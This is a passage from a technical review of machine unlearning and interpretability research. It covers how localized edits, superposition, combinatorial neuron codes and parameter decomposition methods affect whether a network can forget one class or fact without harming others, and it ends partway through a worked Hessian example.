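Some experiments without artificial storage do show gains from choosing the right place to edit. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that causal tracing tends to find the components that turn knowledge into an answer, rather than the earlier "fact lookup" layers that supply the knowledge. When a prompt names an athlete, for example, these layers add the athlete's sport to the activations, and later parts of the network read it out. Editing only the later parts would leave the sport available for other kinds of question.

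They tested this on Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, using 1,567 athletes who each play one of three sports. To find the lookup layers, they trained linear probes to identify the sport at each layer and chose the layers where the probes' accuracy rose quickly. They then trained only the MLPs in those layers to give a wrong sport for 16 or 64 athletes. The loss also included terms for preserving the other facts and general language ability. For comparison, they trained components selected by causal tracing, random components with the same number of weights, and the whole network.

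When the question format changed to multiple choice, models with edited lookup layers chose the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than models whose edited components were chosen in other ways. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the original knowledge after edits based on causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes of the early layers could still identify the original sport almost perfectly after edits based on causal tracing, but much less often after edits to the lookup layers.

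The advantage did not appear in every test. When the task was to change the sport of every basketball player, for example, most choices of components did about equally well. For a broader set of facts, the retraining test did not distinguish between the choices, because little of the knowledge came back with any of them. The probe results are also less independent evidence than the others, since Guo and colleagues had used probes to choose the layers.

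These findings are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, and Guo and colleagues likewise found that causal tracing often did no better than training the whole network. Guo and colleagues add that the choice of layers can affect how deep and lasting an edit is, even if many layers allow an edit that passes the usual tests. But the same lookup layers serve all the athletes, so the gains show that the network has a stage where it retrieves facts, not that one athlete's sport has different weights from another's.

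Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues tested finer masks on an image classifier in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization* (2024). They reset the 16% of a ResNet-18's weights that a mask selected, then retrained those weights without a tenth of the CIFAR-10 photos, the forget set. They compared each mask with a random one that had the same number of weights in each layer. With SalUn's mask, accuracy on the forget set ended 8.3 points above the retrained reference's, compared with 13.3 points for the matching random mask. With their own mask, which selects whole filters, the gap was 2.9 points, compared with 8.6.

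The chosen masks therefore led to more forgetting than random ones, which Habbati and colleagues did not find when they removed whole classes. But the chosen masks also reduced accuracy on new photos more. Accuracy was 3.5 points below the retrained reference with SalUn's mask and 2.6 points below with the filter mask, compared with 1.9 for both random masks. The filter mask increased forgetting much more than it reduced accuracy, so the choice of weights probably did help, but a comparison of the whole trade-off between forgetting and accuracy, like the one by Lee and colleagues, would be more convincing.

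Facts may also differ in how localized they are. Cheng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Perspective and Circuit-Guided Difficulty Metric for Unlearning*, tried to predict how hard a TOFU answer is to forget from its circuit in the original model. They first ran a forgetting method to find answers that were especially easy or hard to remove, and extracted a reference circuit for each kind. The difficulty of any other answer is then

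difficulty = (1 − s_easy) / ((1 − s_easy) + (1 − s_hard))

where s_easy and s_hard are the similarities of its circuit to the two references. An answer with similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 would score 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 0.25, which is fairly easy.

Averaged over four forgetting methods, forgetting was 14.1 points less effective on a forget set with high difficulty scores than on TOFU's usual forget set, and 3.3 points more effective on one with low scores. Performance on the retain set was 2.4 points lower with the hard set and 1.3 points higher with the easy one. The easy answers relied more on connections between early and middle MLPs, and the hard ones on connections near the output. Cheng and colleagues conclude that compact circuits are easier to erase than diffuse ones.

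They did not test this by changing the connections in the circuits. Another measure of difficulty, based on how much small random changes to the weights affect an answer, agreed poorly with theirs (a correlation of −0.27). The circuits of easy answers were compact in that the same few connections appeared in many of them. Easy answers may be easy to forget because they share weights, so one change removes many at once.

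## Why networks share: common features, superposition and interference

Two classes can depend on the same neuron because they share a feature, or because the neuron responds to unrelated features of each. In the toy network, cats and dogs both depend on the fur unit because fur helps to recognise both. Real image classifiers have similar units. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) describes units in a middle layer that respond to textures such as fur and stripes, which many kinds of object have. Other neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a neuron near the output of the image classifier ResNet50 that responds strongly to both lipstick and wild boars.

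If a network loses its fur detector, it loses something it needs to recognise dogs. But it doesn't need to detect boars to recognise lipstick. If removing boars makes it worse at recognising lipstick, the only reason is how it happens to store the two, and a more careful removal method could avoid the damage.

The usual explanation for such odd pairings is a shortage of space. A network can represent a feature (a property of the input) as a direction, which is a pattern of activation across a layer's neurons. A layer with d neurons can hold at most d directions at right angles to each other. In superposition, the network stores more than d features, so some of their directions must overlap. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 ImageNet classes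 from only 512 activations.

### A small model of superposition

Much of the later theory starts from a model that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input x is a list of n numbers, each giving the strength of one feature. A matrix W compresses them into d activations, with d smaller than n, and the same matrix is used to reconstruct the input:

h = Wx

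x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b contains a bias for each feature. The column Wᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature.

Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading of feature j is

‖Wⱼ‖² xⱼ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ) xᵢ

The first term comes from the feature itself. The second is interference, the disturbance that other active features cause in the reading, and it vanishes if the directions are at right angles. In a version of the model without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

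Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

Storing another feature reduces the first sum, but once all d dimensions are in use, it raises the second by at least as much. Such a network therefore stores only the d most important features.

The ReLU changes this. If only feature i is active, with a strength of 1, its interference with feature j costs

Iⱼ · ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²

When the dot product of the two directions is negative and the bias is zero, the ReLU removes the interference, so it adds no loss. A negative bias can also remove small positive interference, though it weakens the true signal.

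Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features, each present or absent, share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1. A positive activation means the first is present, and a negative one means the second is. The network makes a mistake only when both are present, because they cancel out and it decodes both as absent. If each is present independently with probability p, the expected error is 2p². Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an expected error of p. With p = 0.05, sharing reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005.

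Superposition is useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is usually absent. Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. When each was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a regular pentagon. A later analysis of the same model, *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), finds that the stored features can stay at right angles as long as they don't outnumber the dimensions, and must overlap once they do. It also finds that a network may still drop some features. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

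### Features that never occur together

So far the features were independent. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks on pairs of features that were never active together, and the two features in each pair ended up in opposite directions. In the example with one dimension, this would reduce the error from 2p² to zero, because mistakes occur only when both features are active. Features that always occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room, and side by side if there wasn't.

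Class labels are usually mutually exclusive. Each CIFAR-10 photo, for example, has exactly one label. The model therefore predicts that a network short of dimensions will point the labels' directions as far away from each other as their number allows. Three directions in a plane can be 120° apart, and ten directions in nine dimensions can be equally far apart, with a cosine of −1/9 between any two.

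But the prediction applies only to the labels, and the photos contain more than that. Cat photos and dog photos both show fur, and a network can use the same feature for both even though no photo has both labels. In the toy network, the cat row (3, −1, 0) and the dog row (2, 1, 0) have a cosine of 0.71, even though there are as many units as classes. Stevinson and colleagues likewise note that the directions of similar classes can overlap because the classes share structure, and not only because there are more classes than dimensions. ResNet-18 has 512 dimensions for the ten classes of CIFAR-10, so their overlap cannot come from a shortage of dimensions for the labels.

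### The cost of removing a direction

One way to erase a feature is to project out its direction, which means subtracting from every activation vector the part that lies along it:

h′ = h − (u · h) u

where u is the direction scaled to length 1. Another feature whose direction is at an angle θ to u loses a fraction cos²θ of its squared length. Two opposite directions lie on the same line, so projecting out one erases the other completely. Opposition is therefore harmless while the network is in use, but it is the worst arrangement for this kind of erasure.

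The pentagon shows the same pattern. Suppose its five directions all have length 1, and we project out the first.

| Other features | Angle to the first | Reading when only the first is active | Squared length lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbours | 72° | +0.31 | 10% |
| Two on the far side | 144° | −0.81 | 65% |

The ReLU removes the negative readings, so the first feature does not interfere with the two on the far side in normal use. Those two still lose the most when the first feature's direction disappears.

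The damage is also greater than the loss of length suggests. After the projection, the four remaining features lie on one line, two on each side. Each side has one neighbour of the removed feature, with a length of 0.95, and one far feature, with a length of 0.59. The far feature at full strength now produces the same activations as the neighbour at 62% of its strength, so the two cannot be told apart from this layer's activations.

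Instead of using projection, we could forget the first feature by setting the column W₁ to zero, since in this model that column serves the first feature alone. This would stop the network from storing the feature, leave the other four directions unchanged and even reduce interference. The five features have overlapping representations but share no weights. A real network has no separate input for each feature, and changing its weights can do different damage from changing its activations. Still, the example shows that features can be separable even when their directions overlap.

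Unrelated features overlap very little when there are many dimensions. If a direction has length 1, the squares of its components along d perpendicular axes sum to 1. For a random direction, these squares are equal on average, so projecting out one axis removes an expected 1/d of the squared length, or 0.1% with 1,000 dimensions. Projecting out k perpendicular directions removes about k/d, or 5% for 50 of them. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) finds the same 1/d rule for the squared overlaps between strongly represented features in a toy model.

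Even a perfect arrangement has some overlap when there are more features than dimensions. By a bound that Shi and colleagues review, n directions of length 1 in d dimensions have squared overlaps that add up to at least n(n − d)/d. Projecting out one direction therefore costs the others, on average over which one we choose, a total of at least

n/d − 1

This total is 1.5 for the pentagon, the sum of the four losses in the table before rounding. It is 0.95 for 1,000 ImageNet classes in 512 dimensions, an average of about 0.1% for each of the other classes. So a shortage of space alone need not harm any one class much in a wide layer. Serious damage to a particular class suggests that its direction is unusually close to the one removed.

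The size of such a loss does not determine how much accuracy falls. In the toy network, projecting out the direction of the cat row removes half of the squared length of the dog row. But the dog photo's probability of "dog" rises slightly, from 0.72 to 0.75, because the score of its closest competitor, "cat", falls from 2 to 0. The truck row loses only 35% of its squared length, but the truck photo's probability of "truck" falls from 0.95 to 0.83.

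### Related features overlap more

The 1/d rule assumes that features have random directions, but related features do not. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained Elhage and colleagues' model on real text. The features were 10,000 common words, and each example recorded which of them appeared in a Wikipedia passage. With 200 dimensions, the directions of related words formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but returned when training included weight decay, a common penalty on large weights.

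Interference between related words can be useful. A passage that mentions "December" is more likely to mention "Christmas", so if "December" raises the reading for "Christmas", the result is often correct. Relying on these correlations also allows smaller weights. If every word has a direction of length 1, the squared weights add up to the number of words. An arrangement that relies on correlations needs a total of only about the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that is about 1,000 instead of 10,000. This is why weight decay encourages clusters.

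This result blurs the distinction between sharing from a common need and sharing from a shortage of space. The network learned to overlap the two words because it had too few dimensions, but it now uses "December" as evidence for "Christmas". Projecting out one word's direction would remove information that helps with the other. Estimates based on random directions will therefore be too low for closely related classes, such as cats and dogs.

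### Shared neurons with room to spare

A neuron can also respond to several features when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. The simplest case in the survey by Shi and colleagues has two features and two neurons. If the features have the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), both neurons respond to both features, yet the directions are at right angles. Projecting out one direction therefore leaves the other intact, whereas switching off the second neuron removes half of the squared length of both and makes them indistinguishable. Bau and colleagues found that an average unit was important to about 14 kinds of scene, but this does not establish that the directions of those scenes' features overlap.

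Chance early in training can also produce shared neurons. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) summarises theory and experiments in which random starting weights, noise and penalties on the network's complexity align several features with the same neuron, and further training reinforces the overlap. This happens even when the network has enough neurons to give every feature its own.

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025), in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, found an example that they could read directly from the weights. They trained a network with 16 hidden neurons to recognise eight pairs among 16 true-or-false inputs. The correct answer was "true" if both members of at least one pair were true. Two neurons per pair would have been possible, but each pair got a combinatorial code, a set of neurons that overlapped with the sets for other pairs:

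| Pair of inputs | Neurons in its code |
|---|---|
| 3 and 11 | 0, 4, 6, 10, 12, 15 |
| 9 and 13 | 0, 6, 8, 14 |
| 5 and 12 | 6, 8, 9, 10, 15 |

Each neuron in a code adds up its inputs and subtracts a threshold, so it responds strongly when both members of the pair are true. Neuron 4 does this for four pairs. It also responds when inputs 3 and 4 are true, although they belong to different pairs. But the codes of these two inputs share only neurons 0 and 4, while the paired inputs 3 and 11 share all six neurons of their code. Other neurons help suppress false alarms by lowering the output when they detect an input without its partner.

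The network left one of its 16 neurons almost unused, so it was not short of neurons. Adler and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that many more solutions use overlapping codes than separate ones, so training is more likely to end in a solution with overlapping codes.

Similar codes appear when a network has fewer neurons than features. In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained 50 neurons to process 100 features separately. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. The code depended on a loss that raises errors to the fourth power, which penalizes large errors especially heavily. With ordinary squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the rest. A shortage of neurons therefore doesn't always lead to sharing, and sharing can have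 other causes.

According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network. Even identifying a polysemantic neuron is difficult. They describe a study of the language model BERT in which people looked for common themes in the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random direction. The participants found themes in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A pairing like lipstick and boars may therefore reveal little about how the network works.

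### Forgetting in readable codes

Readable codes let researchers see what a forgetting method changes. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks like that of Adler and colleagues, but with groups of four to eight inputs instead of pairs. Each group, called a clause, stood for one concept. In the main experiment, the clauses had no inputs in common but could share neurons.

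They compared three ways to remove a clause:

- Gradient ascent trains the network to make its loss on the clause larger.
- The task-vector method first trains a copy to recognise the clause better, then moves the original network's weights by the same amount in the opposite direction.
- Distillation trains a new network, from random weights, to imitate the old one on data without the clause.

They tuned each method on one setting so that the network no longer recognised the target clause but still recognised the others. Then they retrained the network for up to 60 passes and recorded when it recognised at least 80% of the removed clause's examples. The table gives the median number of passes in the runs that succeeded. A cosine distance of 0 means the weights that encode the clause still point in the same direction, and 1 means the old and new weights are unrelated.

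| Method | Distance from the original code | Retrained on the removed clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.000–0.002 | 7 | 9 | 37 (54% failed) |
| Task vector | 0.004–0.017 | 10 | 10 | 14 (17% failed) |
| Distillation | 0.989–1.013 | 17 | All failed | All failed |

Gradient ascent and the task-vector method had barely changed the code. In many cases the removed clause came back even though the retraining data did not contain it. After distillation, it returned only when the network trained on that clause specifically.

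The large distance after distillation is by itself weak evidence of forgetting, because two networks that start from different random weights would have unrelated codes even if both learned every clause. The recovery test is better evidence, but it counts only correct "true" answers, so a network that answers "true" more often could also pass.

To find out how the clause came back, Kodama and colleagues measured the share of the weights' movement during retraining that was parallel to the change made by forgetting. After the task-vector method, this share averaged between 0.91 and 1.00, depending on the data and the type of neuron. Random movement would give about 0.3 to 0.4 for clauses of this size. The measure doesn't show whether the weights moved back or further away, but since the clause returned, retraining probably reversed much of the original change.

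When clauses also had inputs in common, retraining on the other clauses restored the removed one more often. The share of cases in which retraining failed fell from 54% to 17% after gradient ascent and from 17% to zero after the task-vector method. So common features make recovery easier, but they aren't necessary for it.

### Gathering a skill into fewer neurons

If shared neurons are partly an accident of training, more training might separate them. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) tested this with an artificial task. The network received a string of ones and zeros and had to predict whether the number of ones in certain positions was odd or even. Other digits in the string indicated which positions to count. The researchers trained the network on two skills, each using nine positions, with no overlap between them.

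They then removed neurons, starting with those that mattered least to the first skill, for as long as brief retraining could still restore that skill. Retraining could often restore some of the second skill too. The network had spread both skills over many of the same neurons, even though the skills relied on different parts of the input. The overlap depended strongly on the random starting weights, and in some networks removing neurons did erase the second skill.

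To gather the first skill into fewer neurons, Michaud and colleagues trained the network further on that skill alone with an added penalty:

loss = ordinary loss + λ Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

The inner sum covers all the weights θᵢ into and out of one neuron g, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The square root makes the penalty smaller when the same total squared weight is concentrated in fewer neurons. Two neurons whose squared weights each add up to 1 contribute 1 + 1 = 2 to the outer sum, while a single neuron with the same total of 2 contributes only √2 (about 1.41). After this training, they could remove more neurons without losing the first skill, and they could not restore the second skill by removing any number of neurons. The penalty may not fully explain these results, because a network can also lose a skill when its training data no longer includes it.

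The results were less clear in a real language model. Michaud and colleagues tried to reduce Llama-3.2-1B to a smaller model that predicts Python code. The penalty made neurons easier to remove but slightly worsened the model's predictions, and removing neurons without the penalty and then retraining was more efficient. After moderate retraining, removing randomly chosen parts worked as well as removing those with the lowest estimated importance for Python. This agrees with the random-choice results of Lee and colleagues, and suggests either that the model has no separate set of Python neurons or that the importance scores do not identify it. The researchers did not test whether the smaller models had lost their other skills, so the experiment shows how well a skill survives the loss of neurons but does not show how cleanly it can be separated from the rest.

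## Whether shared weights can be split into separate components

Instead of removing neurons or individual weights, we can write a weight matrix as a sum of other matrices, each of which may involve every weight. Two classes can then share all their weights and still be perfectly separable. Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, where each inner bracket is a row of weights:

W = [[2, 0], [0, 2]] = [[1, 1], [1, 1]] + [[1, −1], [−1, 1]]

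Call the two parts A and B. Suppose cat photos always give this layer the input (1, 1) and truck photos the input (1, −1).

| Weights used | Output for cats | Output for trucks |
|---|---|---|
| W | (2, 2) | (2, −2) |
| W with its top-left entry set to zero | (0, 2) | (0, −2) |
| W minus B, which leaves A | (2, 2) | (0, 0) |

A and B both contribute to all four entries. Setting one entry to zero damages both classes equally, but subtracting B erases the trucks and leaves the cats unchanged.

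An importance map would not show this. Ablating any entry of W changes the two outputs by the same amount, so the maps for cats and trucks are identical and overlap completely. But if we measure inputs and outputs along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) instead, W still has a 2 in each diagonal entry and zeros elsewhere, and now one nonzero weight affects only cats and the other only trucks. The overlap falls to zero although the layer computes the same thing. Overlap counted weight by weight therefore depends on the choice of coordinates. Neurons are special because functions such as ReLU act on each one separately, but the directions a class uses need not line up with them.

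Whether subtracting B leaves other classes unchanged also depends on their inputs. A third class with the input (1, 0) would use both parts, so subtracting B would change its output from (2, 0) to (1, 1).

### What counts as a component

Parameter decomposition searches trained networks for parts like A and B. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, set three requirements for these parts, which they call parameter components:

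- The components add up to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few of them as possible for any one input.
- Each component is as simple as possible.

Requiring the components to add up to W is not enough to single out A and B, because W can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways. For example, [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 0], [0, 2]] also add up to W, but cats and trucks would each need both of them, while each class needs only one of A and B. If all of W were treated as a single component, each input would also need only one component. The simplicity requirement rules this out, because W has rank two, while A and B each have rank one.

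A rank-one matrix takes the dot product of its input with a single direction V, then multiplies a single direction U by the result. For B, both directions are (1, −1). The dot product of V with the cat input is zero, so B outputs zero for cats.

### From attribution to adversarial masks

The original method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), dates from January 2025. It trains a set of components that are each as large as the whole network. For every input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output, keeps those with the highest estimates and switches the others off completely. The average number kept per input across a batch, k, is fixed in advance. Training adjusts the components so that the kept ones reproduce the network's output and the full set adds up to its weights. It also penalizes active components of high rank.

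Older ways of splitting a matrix, such as singular value decomposition, can't find more parts than the matrix's rank. For the pentagon of five features in two dimensions, they would find at most two, but APD found five. The correct answer is known because each feature has its own column of weights. Braun and colleagues report an average cosine similarity of 0.998 between the components and the true columns, and 0.996 for 40 features in ten dimensions. However, the components were only 89% and 94% of the correct length, respectively.

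APD also decomposed a network whose 50 neurons compute a simple function of each of 100 inputs. Although each neuron helped compute the function for several inputs, APD found a component for every input. Some components also partly computed it for a second input.

APD needs a great deal of memory, and its results depend heavily on k, which nobody knows in advance for a real network. Its gradient estimates can also be wrong about which components matter. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems in June 2025. Their method, SPD, splits each matrix into rank-one subcomponents, so it only has to store a U and a V for each. A small network for each subcomponent predicts its causal importance g, a number between 0 and 1, for the current input. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

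m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays on, and one with g = 0 can take any strength. Training requires the output to stay the same whatever the random numbers are, while a penalty pushes every g towards zero.

The random masks are a stricter test than switching off all the unneeded components together. Two components that cancel each other would pass the simpler test, even though removing only one would change the output. SPD also lacks the penalty on component size that probably made APD's components shrink. In the same two superposition models, SPD's components had a similarity of 1.000 to the true columns, and their lengths were within about 1% of the correct ones.

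SPD and APD gave different results for the network with 50 neurons. Both split the weights leading into the neurons into 100 parts, one per input. APD also split the weights leading out of the neurons into about 100 parts, but SPD kept them as a single block that every input needed. Bushnaq and colleagues blame APD's split on a poor choice of k. However, when they raised SPD's penalty on causal importance, SPD also split the block into roughly one part per input, and it reproduced the network's outputs less accurately. Whether a shared block counts as separable therefore depends partly on how much accuracy the researcher will give up for a simpler description.

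Random masks seldom include the most damaging combinations, so the adversarial version, VPD, searches for them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, use gradients to find the mask values that change the output most, within the limits set by g, and train the subcomponents so that even these masks change it little. Without such strict tests, a decomposition could contain an invented component for each training text, which would give the right output for that text but have nothing to do with how the network works.

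VPD also adds a penalty on subcomponents that are necessary for many inputs. A rank-one subcomponent, which counted as simple enough in SPD, can perform two unrelated functions, one for inputs that point along V and another for inputs that point the opposite way.

### A language model in 10,000 parts

Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million weights. They decomposed its 24 main matrices, which hold about 28 million of these weights, into 38,912 subcomponents. After training, 9,972 subcomponents remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of these (2.1%) for each token.

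Many subcomponents have a recognizable role, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening angle brackets. Some are needed for almost all text. Two that direct the model's attention to recent tokens are active on 96.7% and 99.8% of tokens, so decomposition does not make every part of the network specific to a particular kind of text.

The decomposition is only approximate. When the model ran with just the subcomponents that had a causal importance above zero, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after 11.8% of its training. A search for harmful masks also still succeeds if it runs for long enough. The KL divergence, which is zero when the predicted probabilities are unchanged, was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded parts are vital. The researchers would like more robustness, but they argue that complete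 robustness may not be desirable, because an extensive search can exploit tiny effects that hardly ever matter.

One of their examples shows how a lenient test can miss parts that a prediction depends on. The model predicts a closing angle bracket after "< u , v". With masks set to the causal importances, 14 subcomponents were enough to reproduce this prediction, but the same 14 failed completely under adversarial masks. The circuits that other researchers find for a class or a fact may also leave out necessary parts, because most tests of circuits replace everything outside the circuit in one fixed way.

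### Editing and removing components

To test whether subcomponents allow precise changes, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They kept its read direction and changed its write direction to favour the letter "o". The edited model tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, but it did not do the same after every colon.

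They compared the hand edit with LoRA, a common method that adds small trained matrices to a model's weights. LoRA trained on 10 examples disturbed the text around emoticons less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. With 947 examples, LoRA disturbed both less. The researchers had also picked a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated subcomponents. The result therefore shows that editing a subcomponent can be a usable way to change a model's behavior, but not that it works better than ordinary training when there are enough examples.

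Removing a fact is closer to forgetting. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (Christensen and Smith, 2025) applied SPD to GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Suppressing one direction in the first MLP made "golf" much less likely, and suppressing two did the same for "basketball". Unrelated examples changed little. But the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit removed the link from Tiger Woods to golf but not the link from golf to Tiger Woods.

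Decomposing a model with so few sentences is risky because they produce activations in only a few directions, and the components can take arbitrary values in all the others. In *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) therefore train on the target text and ordinary text together. Their method finds subcomponents for the target text and puts everything else in a remainder, which stays fully on for ordinary text.

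The targets were two common lines of Python, "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd". In the four-layer model, a decomposition for both lines had 77 subcomponents. When these were compared with separate decompositions for each line, 18 matched numpy alone, 19 matched pandas alone and 32 matched both. The two very similar facts therefore shared many subcomponents, but each also had some of its own.

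Vigouroux and Sharkey then decomposed a 12-layer model with 85 million weights outside its word tables. Removing the subcomponents specific to the two lines stopped the model from completing either one, while its predictions on other text hardly changed (a KL divergence below 0.01). When they decomposed the model using only the two lines, removing the resulting subcomponents badly damaged its predictions on other text. Christensen and Smith may have avoided this because they removed only the part of the original matrix that lay along each subcomponent's directions, rather than subtracting the whole subcomponent. They also tested on far less text.

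Broader subjects are harder to separate. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 1,638 subcomponents that the four-layer model used for CSS, the language that sets the appearance of web pages. They could not remove them all, because the model also used many of them for other text. Removing individual subcomponents that were rarely active elsewhere made predictions worse on CSS and left predictions on other programming languages unchanged. This kind of removal spares the retain set because it leaves the shared subcomponents in place, but whatever those contribute to the unwanted subject also remains.

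An exploratory experiment in August 2026 tried to destroy the four-layer model's German while preserving its English. It compared ordinary fine-tuning, using LoRA, with training only the strength of one subcomponent that seemed specific to German. Training the subcomponent's strength on four tokens of German text made the model's German predictions no better than random guessing and raised its English loss by less than 0.1. LoRA needed 32 tokens. It also often ruined French, Spanish and Italian, which the training did not protect, while adjusting the subcomponent largely spared French and Spanish but damaged Italian.

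The comparison with LoRA is biased towards the subcomponent, because the decomposition had already used German text and the comparison made no allowance for this. The most successful adjustment also reversed the subcomponent's sign instead of setting it to zero. The adjusted model was therefore suppressing German, and its other weights may still hold much of what it had learned about the language. A model retrained without German would probably do better than random guessing on German text, since it could still predict punctuation and many names.

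### What remains unproved

It is unclear whether a network has one correct set of components. Some evidence suggests that it does. SPD recovers the known components of toy models, and VPD uses about 6,500 to 7,000 subcomponents even when the number available is increased up to eightfold. But Vigouroux and Sharkey report that when the four-layer language model was decomposed twice from different random starting values, the best-matching read and write directions had average cosine similarities of only about 0.5. The components found also depend on how much text is used. Their 77 subcomponents for the two Python lines correspond to at least 1,708 in the full decomposition of the same model.

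Some of this variation may be harmless. If the inputs to the matrix W pointed in every direction, any two perpendicular directions would split it as well as A and B do. W would then be a single component of rank two, and its parts would have no meaning on their own. Bushnaq and colleagues have a method for grouping subcomponents into larger components, but they did not tune it carefully and seldom used it.

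The amount of computation required is another obstacle. In VPD, the network that predicts causal importance has more than 500 million weights, judging by its dimensions, which is many times as many as the matrices it helps to decompose. The announcement of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* nevertheless describes the approach as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Decomposing only the part of interest takes less computation. For CSS, it took about 7% as much as the full decomposition. Even so, Vigouroux and Sharkey call their largest model tiny by the standards of leading language models.

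Methods that use less compute can subtract directions from the weights without decomposing the network. *QR-Erase* (2026), for example, derives directions from the weight changes associated with the forget set and the retain set, discards those the two share, and subtracts the rest.

Braun and colleagues named unlearning as a possible use of parameter decomposition from the start, but none of these experiments shows that removing a component forgets a concept with less damage than the usual forgetting methods. They also do not compare the edited network with a retrained reference or test whether brief retraining restores the knowledge. Redundancy makes the second test especially important, because a method that looks for as few components as possible may find only one of two copies of a fact. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model trained to copy a number in two separate ways,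 and found preliminary signs of it for CSS. Removing the components such a method finds could then leave a working copy in the remainder.

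## How a weight change spreads to other classes, and how editing rules limit the damage

Even if nobody can split a network into clean components, we can estimate what a small change to its weights costs the retain set. Let d be the change, a list with one number for every weight. Its effect on the average retain loss is

change in retain loss ≈ g_r · d + ½ dᵀH_r d

Here g_r is the gradient, and H_r is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives with a row and a column for every weight. The forget set has its own g_f and H_f. If training has fitted almost every photo, both gradients are close to zero, which leaves

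rise in retain loss ≈ ½ dᵀH_r d

rise in forget loss ≈ ½ dᵀH_f d

The rise in retain loss is the price of forgetting. A good edit raises the forget loss a lot for a low price.

### One weight at a time

Suppose for now that the weights act independently, so both matrices are zero off the diagonal. Each diagonal entry is then a weight's importance score, which the diagonal Fisher approximates near an optimum. If a weight has forget importance f and retain importance r, changing it raises the retain loss by r/f for each unit it adds to the forget loss. The table shows, for each of three weights, how much the retain loss rises when changing that weight alone raises the forget loss by 3.

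| Weight | Forget importance | Retain importance | Change needed | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | 8 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.375 |
| w₂ | 6 | 6 | 1.00 | 3 |
| w₃ | 1 | 8 | 2.45 | 24 |

The two importance maps have a Fisher overlap of 0.78, yet forgetting through w₁ does little damage to the retained classes. This can be true even when the overlap is complete. If the retain importances were 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the maps would be proportional and their overlap would be 1, but changing any weight would harm the retained classes only a tenth as much as the forgotten class. The relative damage depends on the ratio of the importances, which overlap alone does not determine.

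A mask that ranks weights only by their importance to the forget set, like SalUn's, doesn't account for this ratio. A mask of the top two weights would contain w₁ and w₂. Changing both by the same amount causes damage of 1.5, four times as much as changing w₁ alone.

### Weights that act together

Real weights interact, and the entries off the diagonal describe how. Take two weights with

H_f = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]] and H_r = [[1, −0.9], [−0.9, 1]]

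Both weights have an importance of 1 for both sets, so the importance maps are identical. Changing either weight alone raises the retain loss exactly as much as the forget loss. But increasing both weights by 1 raises the forget loss by ½(1 + 1 + 1.8) = 1.9 and the retain loss by only ½(1 + 1 − 1.8) = 0.1.

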